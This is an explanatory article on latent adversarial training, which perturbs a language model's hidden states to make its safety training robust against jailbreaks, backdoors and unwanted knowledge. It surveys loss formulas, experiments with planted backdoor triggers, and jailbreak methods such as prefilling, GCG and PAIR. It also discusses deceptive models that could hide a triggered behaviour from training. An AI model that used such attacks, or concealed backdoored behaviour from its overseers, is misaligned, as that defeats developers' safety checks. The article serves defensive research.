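# Untargeted and targeted latent adversaries in language model safety training

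## What is latent adversarial training, and who is the adversary?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a language model to behave safely even on inputs its developers did not foresee. The adversary is an optimisation procedure that makes small changes to the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer. It picks changes that push the model toward bad behaviour, and training then adjusts the model's weights until the model gives the desired answer despite them. Researchers have tried LAT against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it normally refuses) and backdoors (planted behaviours that appear only when a trigger is in the input). They have also used it for unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model.

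Researchers were perturbing the hidden layers of image classifiers by 2018. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a language model with 7 billion parameters, and new variants have continued to appear up to October 2026.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running vector for each token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability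 for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

"Hidden state" and "latent" both mean the contents of the residual stream at some layer. For a prompt of $s$ tokens and vectors of length $d$, this is an $s \times d$ table of numbers, and perturbing it means adding another table of the same shape. Every later layer reads from the stream, so a change after layer 8 affects everything the model computes from layer 9 on. Casper and colleagues also tried perturbing queries, keys and values, the intermediate quantities a layer uses to decide which tokens to draw on, but perturbing the residual stream consistently worked best.

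### What refusal training leaves behind

Developers normally teach a model to decline harmful requests through refusal training, which is ordinary fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, with no adversary. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with a two-part loss, in which one part raises the probability of the refusal and the other lowers the probability of a harmful answer to the same request.

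Safety fine-tuning works well on plain requests. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained for safety, gave no harmful answers to their direct requests. But when the attacker supplied the opening words of the answer, about 28% of attempts succeeded. The model could evidently still produce harmful answers, and the fine-tuning had mostly changed when it did so.

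Researchers have also recovered abilities that a model supposedly lacked by deleting some of its weights or briefly fine-tuning it on a few examples. Both LAT papers repeat a comparison from earlier work, which likens fine-tuning to modifying a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) gave the example of Cygnet, a model that the company Gray Swan AI had built to be very robust. Within about a day of its release, red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) had used simple prompts to get instructions for Molotov cocktails from it.

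Most of this evidence is about behaviour, but "suppressed, not removed" is a claim about what happens inside the model. LAT's advocates hope that it removes the mechanisms responsible for the bad behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support this hypothesis but do not yet confirm it.

### Find the worst case, then train on it

The usual next step after refusal training is adversarial training, which searches for inputs on which the model fails and trains on them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the standard formulation for image classifiers, which can mislabel a photo after pixel changes too small for a person to see. The training repeats two steps. The inner step searches, within a fixed size limit, for the change to the image that maximizes the classifier's loss, a number measuring how wrong it is.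 The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered image. The best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks tried, and the network for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photos, kept 46%.

The inner step takes little compute for images because pixel values are continuous, so the gradient gives the direction in which to change every pixel at once to raise the loss fastest. Text is made of discrete tokens, and no word lies one percent of the way from "make" to "bake", so a search over prompts has to swap tokens and check each candidate, repeatedly, for every training example. Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with R2D2, an adversarial training method that builds attack strings by this kind of search. R2D2 needed several thousand times as many passes through the model as refusal training did, and it still trains the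 model only against the kinds of attack that the search can find.

Hidden states are continuous, so the adversary can use gradients again. Some earlier work perturbed the token vectors before the first layer (embedding-space adversarial training), while LAT perturbs the hidden states at deeper layers. Casper and colleagues argue that deeper layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract way, so a small perturbation there may trigger a failure that would otherwise require a very unusual prompt.

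With the usual limit on size, they train on this objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\delta_i}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\ y_i\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $i$ counts the training examples. Each example has a prompt $x_i$ and a desired output $y_i$, such as a refusal. The function $f_\theta$ is the part of the model up to the attacked layer, so $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the hidden state there, and $g_\theta$ is the rest of the model, which turns that hidden state into an output. The perturbation is $\delta_i$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is typically the negative logarithm of the model's probability of $y_i$, so it rises as the desired output becomes less likely. The double bars denote the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the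 largest norm that the trainer allows. In the inner step, the adversary finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most on each example, and in the outer step, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). In training against an L2 budget it goes roughly like this:

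1. Start with a perturbation of zero, or a small random one.
2. Run the model with the perturbation added, and compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the perturbation.
3. Move the perturbation a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If its norm now exceeds $\epsilon$, shrink it back to exactly $\epsilon$. This is the "projection". With a budget of 2.5, a two-number perturbation of (3, 4), whose norm is 5, becomes (1.5, 2).
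5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Freeze the perturbation and update the model's weights to lower the loss in its presence. Then take new examples and start again against the updated model.

(The procedure is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were tightly bunched, with no extreme outliers, so a single run was unlikely to miss a much worse perturbation that another run would have found.

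A model could meet the outer step's objective by refusing everything. To prevent this, Sheshadri and colleagues either alternate LAT with normal fine-tuning on harmless conversations or penalise the model when its predictions on harmless prompts drift from those of the original model.

### The trainer plays the adversary

In latent adversarial training, the trainer runs an adversary that edits the running model's hidden states. The adversary stands in for inputs that will cause trouble after release but that nobody has thought of yet, such as a new jailbreak or the trigger of an undiscovered backdoor. Casper and colleagues are not considering an attacker with access to the latent space, and making the model resistant to latent perturbations is not their final goal. Casper compares the approach to structural engineering, where a building may be designed for five times the greatest load it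 should ever carry.

Perturbed hidden states are an imperfect stand-in for jailbreak prompts. Many hidden states that the adversary can produce correspond to no text, so some of the training covers situations that cannot arise. A jailbreak prompt is also a different text from the plain request, so its hidden states are not guaranteed to lie within $\epsilon$ of the plain request's. Mądry and colleagues used a limit that described the attacks they cared about, so they could say that a low adversarial loss rules out all of them. In LAT the limit describes a neighbourhood of hidden states, and only experiments can show whether robustness there carries over to real prompts.

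The idea grew out of a worry about rare, catastrophic failures, some years before anyone tried it on a large language model. Casper and colleagues credit blog posts by three people. Paul Christiano, in "Worst-case guarantees" (2019), discussed training an adversary to look for inputs on which a model fails badly. But some of these inputs are impossible to construct. His example, as Hubinger (2019) recounts it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, is a deceptive model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had managed to factor. No adversary could write that prompt, yet the factors might well be published one day. Christiano therefore proposed letting the adversary describe a situation, a "pseudo-input", instead of producing the input itself. For this to work, a good model must still be able to avoid misbehaving on every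 pseudo-input, and the adversary must be able to easily find one on which the model misbehaves, if any exists.

Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, made the relaxation concrete enough to program. A "Surgeon" edits the activations of an "Agent" to make it do badly, and training updates the Agent while treating the edits as fixed. If the Agent misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, the Surgeon can trigger the misbehavior by reproducing the internal change the factors would cause, without finding the factors themselves. Jermyn noted that an unlimited Surgeon always wins, since it can overwrite the last layer with the forbidden word, and proposed keeping it away from the final layers, letting it edit perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each edit. A commenter suggested a single limit on the total size of the edits, measured for instance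 by the L2 norm, which would let the Surgeon make a few large edits or many small ones. Later language-model experiments use this form.

Another commenter raised a still unresolved objection that the training might reward a model for making its internals unreadable to the Surgeon while keeping the bad behaviour. The person who replied agreed that this pressure exists but hoped that genuine robustness would be easier to learn. Jermyn also thought that the method had to run from the start of training, before a model could become robustly deceptive. The language-model experiments instead apply it to models that have already finished their main training.

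### Attacks, graders and benchmarks

To find out whether LAT helps, researchers attack the finished model with real text. The same few attacks recur in nearly every comparison:

- **Direct request:** the harmful question, asked plainly.
- **Prefilling:** the attacker writes the first words of the model's own answer, as if it had already agreed.
- **GCG (greedy coordinate gradient):** an automated search that uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens, often gibberish, to attach to the request. It needs access to the weights.
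- **PAIR:** a second language model rewrites the request repeatedly in light of the target's replies.
- **AutoDAN:** an automated search that keeps the prompt readable, which is why *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), a work on detecting jailbreaks, labels it "stealthy".
- **Many-shot:** a long prompt full of examples in which an assistant complies. Sheshadri and colleagues combine it with GCG.

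A grader, usually another language model, judges whether each attack drew out something harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that it counts as successes. Graders make mistakes. StrongREJECT, a common grader, is designed to avoid crediting failed attacks, but when Sheshadri and colleagues read the answers themselves, they estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" might be false. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses StrongREJECT but reports its average score instead of a success rate, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

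Two other tests check whether the model is still useful. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. MT-Bench poses open-ended questions and uses a language model to rate the answers. Neither detects over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. To test for that, researchers need a separate set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

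These tests don't show what the adversary should do during training. In the objective above, the adversary lowers the probability of the refusal, and it succeeds equally well whether the model answers a request for bomb instructions with nonsense or with the instructions. The inner step can use a different loss from the outer one. Chen and colleagues observe that LAT methods differ mainly in how they construct the perturbation. For instance, the adversary can push the model toward a particular harmful answer or remove the internal signal associated with refusing.

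## What does an adversary that only maximises loss do, and what has it achieved?

The simplest inner adversary only tries to raise the same loss that training minimises, which makes the desired output less likely. Casper and colleagues call such attacks "untargeted" because they have no specific bad output as a goal. The adversary needs a prompt and a good answer to it, but not harmful text, a backdoor's trigger, or a description of the failure that the training should prevent.

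### Any route to a higher loss

An untargeted adversary chooses the perturbation that most increases the model's loss on the desired answer, summed over the answer's tokens. Suppose the desired answer opens with "Sorry" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. One small perturbation might make the model open with "Sure" most of the time, which lowers the probability of "Sorry" to 0.1 and raises the loss to 2.3. Another might make the model output mostly gibberish, which lowers the probability of "Sorry" to 0.05 and raises the loss to 3.0. The untargeted adversary chooses the second perturbation, although the first matters far more for preventing harmful answers.

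When Casper and colleagues trained a chat model this way, the desired outputs were good replies from chat datasets, so the adversary made those replies less likely. Later jailbreak studies apply the same objective to harmful prompts, where the desired output is a refusal. The adversary then makes refusal less likely without specifying what the model does instead. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues also used no target text, but their adversary was optimised to produce large and varied changes in the deeper hidden states.

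### Why leave the target out?

A target helps only against failures the developer has already identified. In his talk, Casper calls the space of possible prompts "beyond hyper-astronomically large". Red teamers can only search it with heuristics, so some failures will always surface after release. He wants to shrink the gap between the failures developers find and the ones they miss, and to estimate its size.

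A perturbation can trigger a backdoor that responds only to one rare keyword, even if nobody has found the keyword. As in Jermyn's RSA-2048 example, it does this by reproducing the internal change that the keyword causes. Such a perturbation also meets the untargeted adversary's goal of raising the loss, because next-token probabilities sum to one and making the planted output likely makes the desired text unlikely. If training then makes the model insensitive to that internal change, the real keyword should stop working too.

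Some of the perturbed hidden states don't correspond to any real input. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an adversary that can go beyond what prompts produce may cover inputs that the developers failed to think of.

This argument shows that the adversary could find the backdoor, but not that it will. Gibberish, a change of subject and a wrong fact also raise the loss, and with a limited perturbation budget, the gradient leads toward whichever failure is closest. The weight update might also protect the desired text without changing the pathway from the keyword to the planted output. The method therefore needs to be tested on failures that the experimenters know about but the training procedure has no information about.

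### Plant a failure, then train without mentioning it

Casper and colleagues built such a test in two stages. They first fine-tuned a model on poisoned data, which planted backdoors. They then fine-tuned it again on clean data that contained no example of any backdoor, and compared three ways of doing this second stage:

- **Latent adversarial training**, with the untargeted adversary perturbing one hidden layer.
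- **Embedding-space adversarial training**, with the same kind of adversary perturbing the token vectors before the first layer.
- **Random latent perturbations**, which have the same norm as the latent adversary's perturbations but point in random directions.

The random perturbations are a control. Training a network with noise can make it more robust even if the noise doesn't expose any weakness. If random noise worked as well as the adversary, the benefit would come from the noise, and searching for failures would waste compute.

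In high dimensions, random noise is a much weaker adversary than its norm suggests. A random vector of length $\epsilon$ spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all $d$ dimensions, so its typical component along any one direction is $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$. The vectors in Llama-2-7B-chat have 4,096 dimensions, so if a backdoor corresponds to one direction in a token's vector, noise moves the vector along that direction about 1/64 as far as a perturbation of the same norm aimed entirely along it.

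Casper and colleagues trained with each method several times, using different perturbation budgets, and measured robustness and performance on clean data at several points in each run. They then compared the methods by their Pareto frontiers, which consist of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures at once. This is fairer than comparing single runs, because a trainer can nearly always gain some robustness by giving up clean performance.

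### Eight nonsense sentences in Llama-2-7B-chat

For text generation, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples to imitate a model that has learned from web data containing harmful text. They planted eight backdoors by poisoning 25 of the desirable examples for each. The triggers were the first eight words of the NATO phonetic alphabet, and each response was a nonsense sentence. For example, the response to "charlie" was "That stolen figurine would hide creatively for an unknown grapefruit!"

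They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples with each of the three kinds of perturbation. They applied the latent perturbations at hidden layer 4 of 32 and clipped the perturbed values to the range found in the unperturbed batch. To see what the model had forgotten, they measured its loss on unseen desirable text, on unseen undesirable text, and on the planted sentences. A good result is a low loss on the first and a high loss on the other two. A higher loss on undesirable text means the model is less likely to produce those texts word for word, which is only indirect evidence about what it would write if asked for something harmful.

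The whole experiment ran twice, once on Anthropic-HH and once on BeaverTails. Anthropic-HH consists of pairs of chat replies, one of which people preferred over the other. BeaverTails, from a group at Peking University, consists of replies labelled "harmless" or "harmful".

On BeaverTails, models given latent training forgot more of the harmful text than models given embedding-space training, for the same loss on harmless text. On Anthropic-HH, the results of all the methods fell roughly on one line, so whatever raised the loss on rejected replies also raised it on preferred ones. Casper and colleagues infer that the two sets of replies are very similar. A rejected reply is often the slightly worse of two acceptable ones, and a model can hardly forget it while remembering the other. The Anthropic-HH result is therefore weak evidence about any of the methods.

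The backdoor results showed the opposite pattern. Latent training removed the backdoors better on Anthropic-HH, and embedding-space training removed them better on BeaverTails, though the eight backdoors were the same in both. BeaverTails backdoor removal was the only experiment in the study where embedding-space training broadly did better. Casper and colleagues report the reversal without explaining it, but it fits the weakness in the argument for untargeted perturbation. The training objective doesn't refer to the backdoors, so their removal is a side effect and can easily depend on the training text.

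### Training that entrenched the backdoors

In some runs, the model's loss on the planted sentences fell during the second stage, so the model became more likely to recite them, even though none of that stage's data contained a backdoor. This happened in both datasets with latent, embedding-space and random perturbations, under certain settings and at certain stopping times.

The random-noise runs show that entrenchment doesn't require an adversary. The study compared only the three perturbation methods and did not include plain fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the perturbations contributed at all or whether any further training on similar text would have had the same effect.

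The dependence on stopping time is awkward for developers. Casper and colleagues could see the backdoors strengthen because they had planted them and could measure the loss on each one. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists can't make that measurement, and so can't use it to choose the setting or when to stop.

Casper and colleagues compare their result with Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which reported that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its backdoor trigger better and so hide the unsafe behaviour. The trigger in that study was a prompt indicating that the year was 2024. The similarity may be superficial, because a model can learn to recognise its trigger more precisely from adversarial examples but not from random noise in its hidden states.

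Results from backdoor experiments also seem to be fragile in general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication on the Alignment Forum, found that whether training removes a backdoor depends on the model, on the optimiser used to insert the backdoor (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates), and on whether the backdoor was inserted with distilled reasoning, where the model learns from worked-out reasoning that the trainers then remove. Some of these effects were the opposite of Anthropic's. Casper and colleagues inserted their language-generation backdoors in one model and in one way, so I would put little weight on which method did best on which dataset.

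### Two-label classifiers make the adversary's job easier

The untargeted adversary has a better record on text classifiers, as one would expect when there are only two labels. A classifier cannot output gibberish, and lowering the probability of the right label raises the probability of the wrong one by the same amount. An adversary that maximises the loss on the right label therefore pushes the classifier towards the only error it can make.

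Casper and colleagues tested this setting with DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that they fine-tuned to detect whether a passage describes someone being injured. They again planted eight backdoors, each a one- or two-sentence text with the wrong label, repeated 250 times in the training data. One text described a robot violently attacking someone and was labelled "non-injurious". In the second stage they perturbed hidden layer 3 of 24. They tested the classifier on ordinary passages, on the eight planted texts, and on passages people had written to fool such a classifier.

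The gains on text were small. Casper and colleagues summarise each method by the area under its Pareto frontier, and latent training improved this area by 1.1% more than embedding-space training for the human-written attacks and by 1.0% more for the backdoors. Some of the best checkpoints came from the other methods, and latent training did better mainly in the middle of the frontier, where clean and robust performance are most evenly balanced. On images, where they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 classifier, latent training beat adversarial training on pixels by 68% for unfamiliar attacks, 68% for backdoors triggered by a small patch, and 1.5% for backdoors triggered by a natural feature.

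He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, which uses untargeted latent training as a baseline for a more efficient method. They turned three language models into two-label classifiers and attacked them with GCG, which appended ten tokens to each text. The outer training step minimises the loss on the clean text plus the loss under the perturbation, so the model learns to resist perturbations while staying accurate on ordinary inputs. The table gives the percentage of 100 test texts that a classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The IMDB task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, EnronSpam is a spam-detection task, and PasswordMatch is an artificial task with very short inputs.

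| Task and model | No defence | R2D2 | Embedding-space | Latent, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 58 | 8 | 2 |
| IMDB, Qwen-2.5-3B | 99 | 35 | 35 | 10 |
| IMDB, Pythia-1.4B | 97 | 19 | 19 | 14 |
| EnronSpam, Pythia-1.4B | 96 | 11 | not reported | 29 |
| PasswordMatch, Pythia-1.4B | 92 | 4 | not reported | 88 |

On film reviews the latent adversary beat both alternatives with every model, but accuracy on clean text fell by one to five percentage points. It barely helped on PasswordMatch, where inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten extra tokens change a large part of what the model reads. He and colleagues conclude that latent training in general transfers poorly to attack strings about as long as the prompt. R2D2, which trains on real GCG strings, did far better on PasswordMatch. The poor transfer looks like an expected effect of the perturbation budget.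 Training covers hidden states near the original ones, and an attack that rewrites half the input probably moves them outside that range.

The evaluation also favoured the method in a few ways. He and colleagues let the adversary perturb only the last 20 tokens, to match where the attack strings would go, and they report the best layer and budget from a sweep. The attack was fairly weak, because GCG ran for only ten rounds. The study covers only classifiers and leaves open whether the robustness carries over to models that write free text.

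### How far does noise alone go?

In Casper and colleagues' experiments, latent training at the best layer usually beat both random perturbations and embedding-space training, which suggests that the direction of the perturbation matters. Random noise alone later had sizeable effects in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). That study rescales the noise so that its mean and standard deviation match those of the hidden state it disturbs. The noise vector is then exactly as long as the hidden state, so it is a large disturbance even though its direction is random.

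They collected 4,862 cases in which such noise, added at a particular layer, turned a model's safe answer into an unsafe one. They then fine-tuned models for 20 steps to give the original safe answer while the same kind of noise was added at the layer where it had caused the failure. Finally, they averaged the new weights with the old ones, choosing a mixture that kept accuracy on a common-sense quiz within five points of the original model's.

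On held-out cases, the noise attack's success rate, averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours, fell from 57% to 22% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 29% to 9% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three models' scores on school-level maths problems dropped by one to four points.

Gu and colleagues call this "adversarial" training, but no inner step searches for a perturbation that raises the loss. The main test uses the same kind of noise as the training, so it mostly shows that models can learn to withstand noise they were trained on. They ran no comparison with a loss-maximising adversary. The control in Casper and colleagues' study gives more direct evidence on whether the search is worth the extra computation, and there the search's advantage on text was modest.

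### No jailbreaks in the first study

Casper and colleagues did not test any of their models against jailbreaks, and the largest model they trained was Llama-2-7B-chat. They also found latent training less predictable and harder to configure than embedding-space training. The results depended on the layer, and they found no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation. They tried several layers and kept one with good clean and robust scores. A developer defending against an unseen failure has no robust score to tune on, so they would probably get somewhat smaller margins than the published ones.

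The journal version, which Casper and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, still concludes that latent training "usually" improves both clean performance and robustness to new attacks. "Usually" is generous for the language-generation experiments, where latent training did better than embedding-space training in two of the four comparisons, worse in one and equally well in one.

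Casper and colleagues proposed a different adversary, as future work, for failures that a developer can name in advance. They suggested training a language model never to output any of a set of harmful strings, even under attack from a weakly restricted latent adversary. They thought this might work for unlearning or as a defence against jailbreaks. Later in 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues built a targeted adversary and compared it with an untargeted one. Training against the untargeted one worked about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

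## How does an adversary with a harmful target differ?

A targeted adversary steers the model toward a particular bad output. Given a request for bomb instructions, it searches for the perturbation that makes a written-out set of instructions most likely, whereas an untargeted adversary only makes a refusal less likely. In both cases, the weight update trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation, so the target mainly changes which perturbations the model is trained to withstand.

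### Attack, defence and benign losses

To defend against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues train on triples, each consisting of a harmful prompt, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. Let $P_\delta(y)$ be the probability the model gives to $y$ when the perturbation $\delta$ is present in its hidden states. Within its budget, the adversary minimises the attack loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\delta(\tilde y)\;-\;\log\big(1-P_\delta(y)\big)$$

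The "toward" term, $-\log P_\delta(\tilde y)$, falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, and the "away" term, $-\log(1-P_\delta(y))$, falls as the refusal becomes less likely. The away term is large only while the model is confident about refusing. It is 4.6 when the refusal has a probability of 0.99, 0.7 when the probability is 0.5, and 0.05 when the probability is 0.05. Once the refusal is unlikely, the adversary can lower its loss much further only by making the harmful answer more likely.

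These formulas assign a single probability to a whole answer. Any particular long refusal has a tiny probability, even if the model is almost certain to refuse in some wording, so the away term would always be close to zero. Sheshadri and colleagues write their unlearning losses as sums over tokens, and the jailbreak losses presumably work the same way.

The model's weights then move to reduce the defence loss, which has the same form with the two answers swapped:

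$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P_\delta(y)\;-\;\log\big(1-P_\delta(\tilde y)\big)$$

This is the two-part loss that Sheshadri and colleagues use for refusal training, computed with the perturbation present. They therefore describe the attack as refusal training with the labels flipped.

The benign loss uses ordinary conversations and no perturbation. For Llama-2 it is the usual fine-tuning loss on the replies in UltraChat, a public set of chat conversations. For Llama-3 it is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those of a frozen copy of the original. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results with the KL version. They suggest that imitating the dataset's replies may hurt a model that already writes better ones. Chen and colleagues instead kept the perturbations on for harmless prompts too, so their model must also stay helpful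 under attack.

The adversary perturbs only the prompt's tokens, because the attack and the defence use the same prompt but different answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a harmful prompt can lead to a refusal, a harmful answer or gibberish, and the adversary has two perturbations available, A and B.

| Perturbation | Refusal | Harmful answer | Gibberish | Untargeted loss (adversary wants it high) | Targeted attack loss (adversary wants it low) |
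|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 0.51 |

As in the earlier "Sorry" example, the untargeted adversary picks A, which produces gibberish, and the model practises recovering from it. The targeted adversary picks B because its targeted attack loss is lower, at $-\log 0.75 - \log 0.80$ (natural logarithms), or 0.51, against 3.05 for A. The model therefore practises not complying.

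The defence loss is almost the same under A (3.05) and B (3.00), but the updates are very different. If the model converts a score for each ending into a probability, the update pushes the harmful answer's score down in proportion to that answer's current probability. The push is therefore fifteen times as strong under B as under A.

If a model could only refuse or comply, like a classifier with two labels, both adversaries would rank every perturbation the same way. The benefit of a target therefore depends on how easily a perturbation within the budget can make the model do something else, such as output gibberish.

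### Preference pairs

To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues combined the adversary with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of replies, one better than the other. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself and rewards it for raising the better reply's probability, relative to the copy, by more than the worse reply's. The adversary minimises the DPO loss with the pair reversed:

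$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\delta(\tilde y)}{P^*(\tilde y)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\delta(y)}{P^*(y)}\right)$$

$P^*$ is the frozen copy's probability without any perturbation. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The model trains on the same loss with the two replies swapped, so it learns to prefer the harmless reply to the harmful one. A benign DPO loss also trains it to prefer helpful replies to unhelpful ones on unperturbed prompts.

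The frozen copy's probabilities don't depend on the perturbation, so this adversary only tries to raise the ratio of $P_\delta(\tilde y)$ to $P_\delta(y)$. In the invented example, another perturbation, C, could give the refusal a probability of 0.001, the harmful answer 0.01 and gibberish 0.989. The ratio is 10 for C and 3.75 for B, so the preference adversary picks C, even though the model would almost always output gibberish. The attack loss from the jailbreak experiments is 4.61 for C and 0.51 for B, so the adversary that minimizes this loss still picks B. The formula allows perturbations like C, but whether real perturbations behave this way is an empirical question.

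The same ratio appears in later work on harmful prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses latent adversarial training as a comparison method. Its adversary maximises the loss on the harmless answer minus the loss on the harmful one, which is the logarithm of the ratio, and the model minimises it. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) also use an adversary that raises the harmful answer's log-probability minus the refusal's. All three adversaries have a harmful target, but they may not pick the same perturbations as the adversary that Sheshadri and colleagues used against jailbreaks.

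### Toward-only adversaries for unlearning

In unlearning, the target is the text the model should forget, such as the Harry Potter books or a collection of biology and cybersecurity documents. The adversary that Sheshadri and colleagues use has only a toward term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\sum_j \log P_\delta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the $j$-th token of the text and $t_{<j}$ is everything before it. The adversary makes each next token more likely, in effect helping the model remember the text. In the simplest version, the model minimises $-\sum_j \log(1-P_\delta(t_j\mid t_{<j}))$ while the perturbation is still there, along with an ordinary loss on text it should still remember. For Harry Potter, the model also trains toward a generic rewrite of the books.

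Sheshadri and colleagues also paired this adversary with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's hidden states on the unwanted text toward a fixed random vector and keeps its hidden states on other text close to their original values. Only the adversary's loss then uses next-token probabilities. The two losses don't need to mirror each other the way the jailbreak losses do.

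### Perturbing the token vectors

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) used harmful targets in embedding-space adversarial training in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, two months before Sheshadri and colleagues. An embedding-space adversary can be targeted or untargeted, because "embedding-space" describes where the adversary acts and "targeted" describes what it aims for. The one Casper and colleagues used for comparison was untargeted.

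Xhonneux and colleagues call their method continuous adversarial training, or CAT. The adversary takes ten steps. At each step it moves every entry of every token vector by a fixed amount, in whichever direction makes the harmful answer more likely. Each token has its own budget of 5 to 10% of the average size of the model's token vectors, depending on the model. The adversary has no away term. The model then minimises:

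$$-\log P_\delta(y)\;+\;\log P_\delta(\tilde y)\;-\;\log P(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The last term is a utility loss on an ordinary prompt $x_u$ and its answer $y_u$, without a perturbation.

The away term in CAT, $\log P_\delta(\tilde y)$, differs from the $-\log(1-P_\delta(\tilde y))$ that Sheshadri and colleagues use. Reducing the harmful answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers their term by about 0.01 and the CAT term by 4.6. The CAT term keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, so Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs beyond which a loss term counts for only a thousandth as much. They also tried the $-\log(1-P_\delta(\tilde y))$ form, which levels off, and could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. Sheshadri and colleagues used that form successfully, and Hu and colleagues found that removing the cut-offs improved robustness. The studies also differ in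 where they perturb the model and how they protect ordinary abilities, so they don't show which form is better.

Hu and colleagues also removed the perturbation budget to have fewer settings to tune, so only the number of steps limits the adversary.

A second algorithm from Xhonneux and colleagues, CAPO, uses preference pairs. It resembles DPO but trains the gap between the two answers toward a fixed value instead of making it as large as possible. This keeps the model close to the original, so CAPO needs no utility data. The frozen copy receives the unperturbed prompt because perturbing its input made training unstable. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Google's small Gemma model with CAPO but without the adversary, it gained no robustness, so the perturbations were responsible for the improvement, at least for that model.

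It isn't obvious why training a model to resist perturbed token vectors should help against attacks in real text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a partial explanation. They study a simplified transformer that predicts numbers from examples in its prompt, and test it on prompts in which an attacker has altered the last few examples. They prove an upper bound on its error under this attack, and the bound falls as the adversary used in training is allowed to make larger changes to the embeddings. That adversary maximises prediction error, so the theorem covers the benefit of perturbing embeddings but not whether a harmful target helps. The model is also much simpler than a chat model.

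Sheshadri and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their main jailbreak defence perturbs the token vectors and four hidden layers.

### What each adversary needs

The table lists the text each adversary requires. Every method also needs ordinary text or some other way to protect the model's general abilities.

| Adversary | Prompts | Text it makes less likely | Text it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
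| Untargeted (Casper and colleagues) | Ordinary chat | The good reply | None |
| Away-from-refusal | Harmful requests | A refusal | None |
| Targeted, against jailbreaks (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Harmful requests | A refusal | A harmful answer |
| Targeted, with preference pairs (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Prompts from preference data | The harmless reply | The harmful reply |
| Targeted, in embedding space (Xhonneux and colleagues) | Harmful requests | None | A harmful answer |
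| Toward-only, for unlearning (Sheshadri and colleagues) | None | None | The text to forget |

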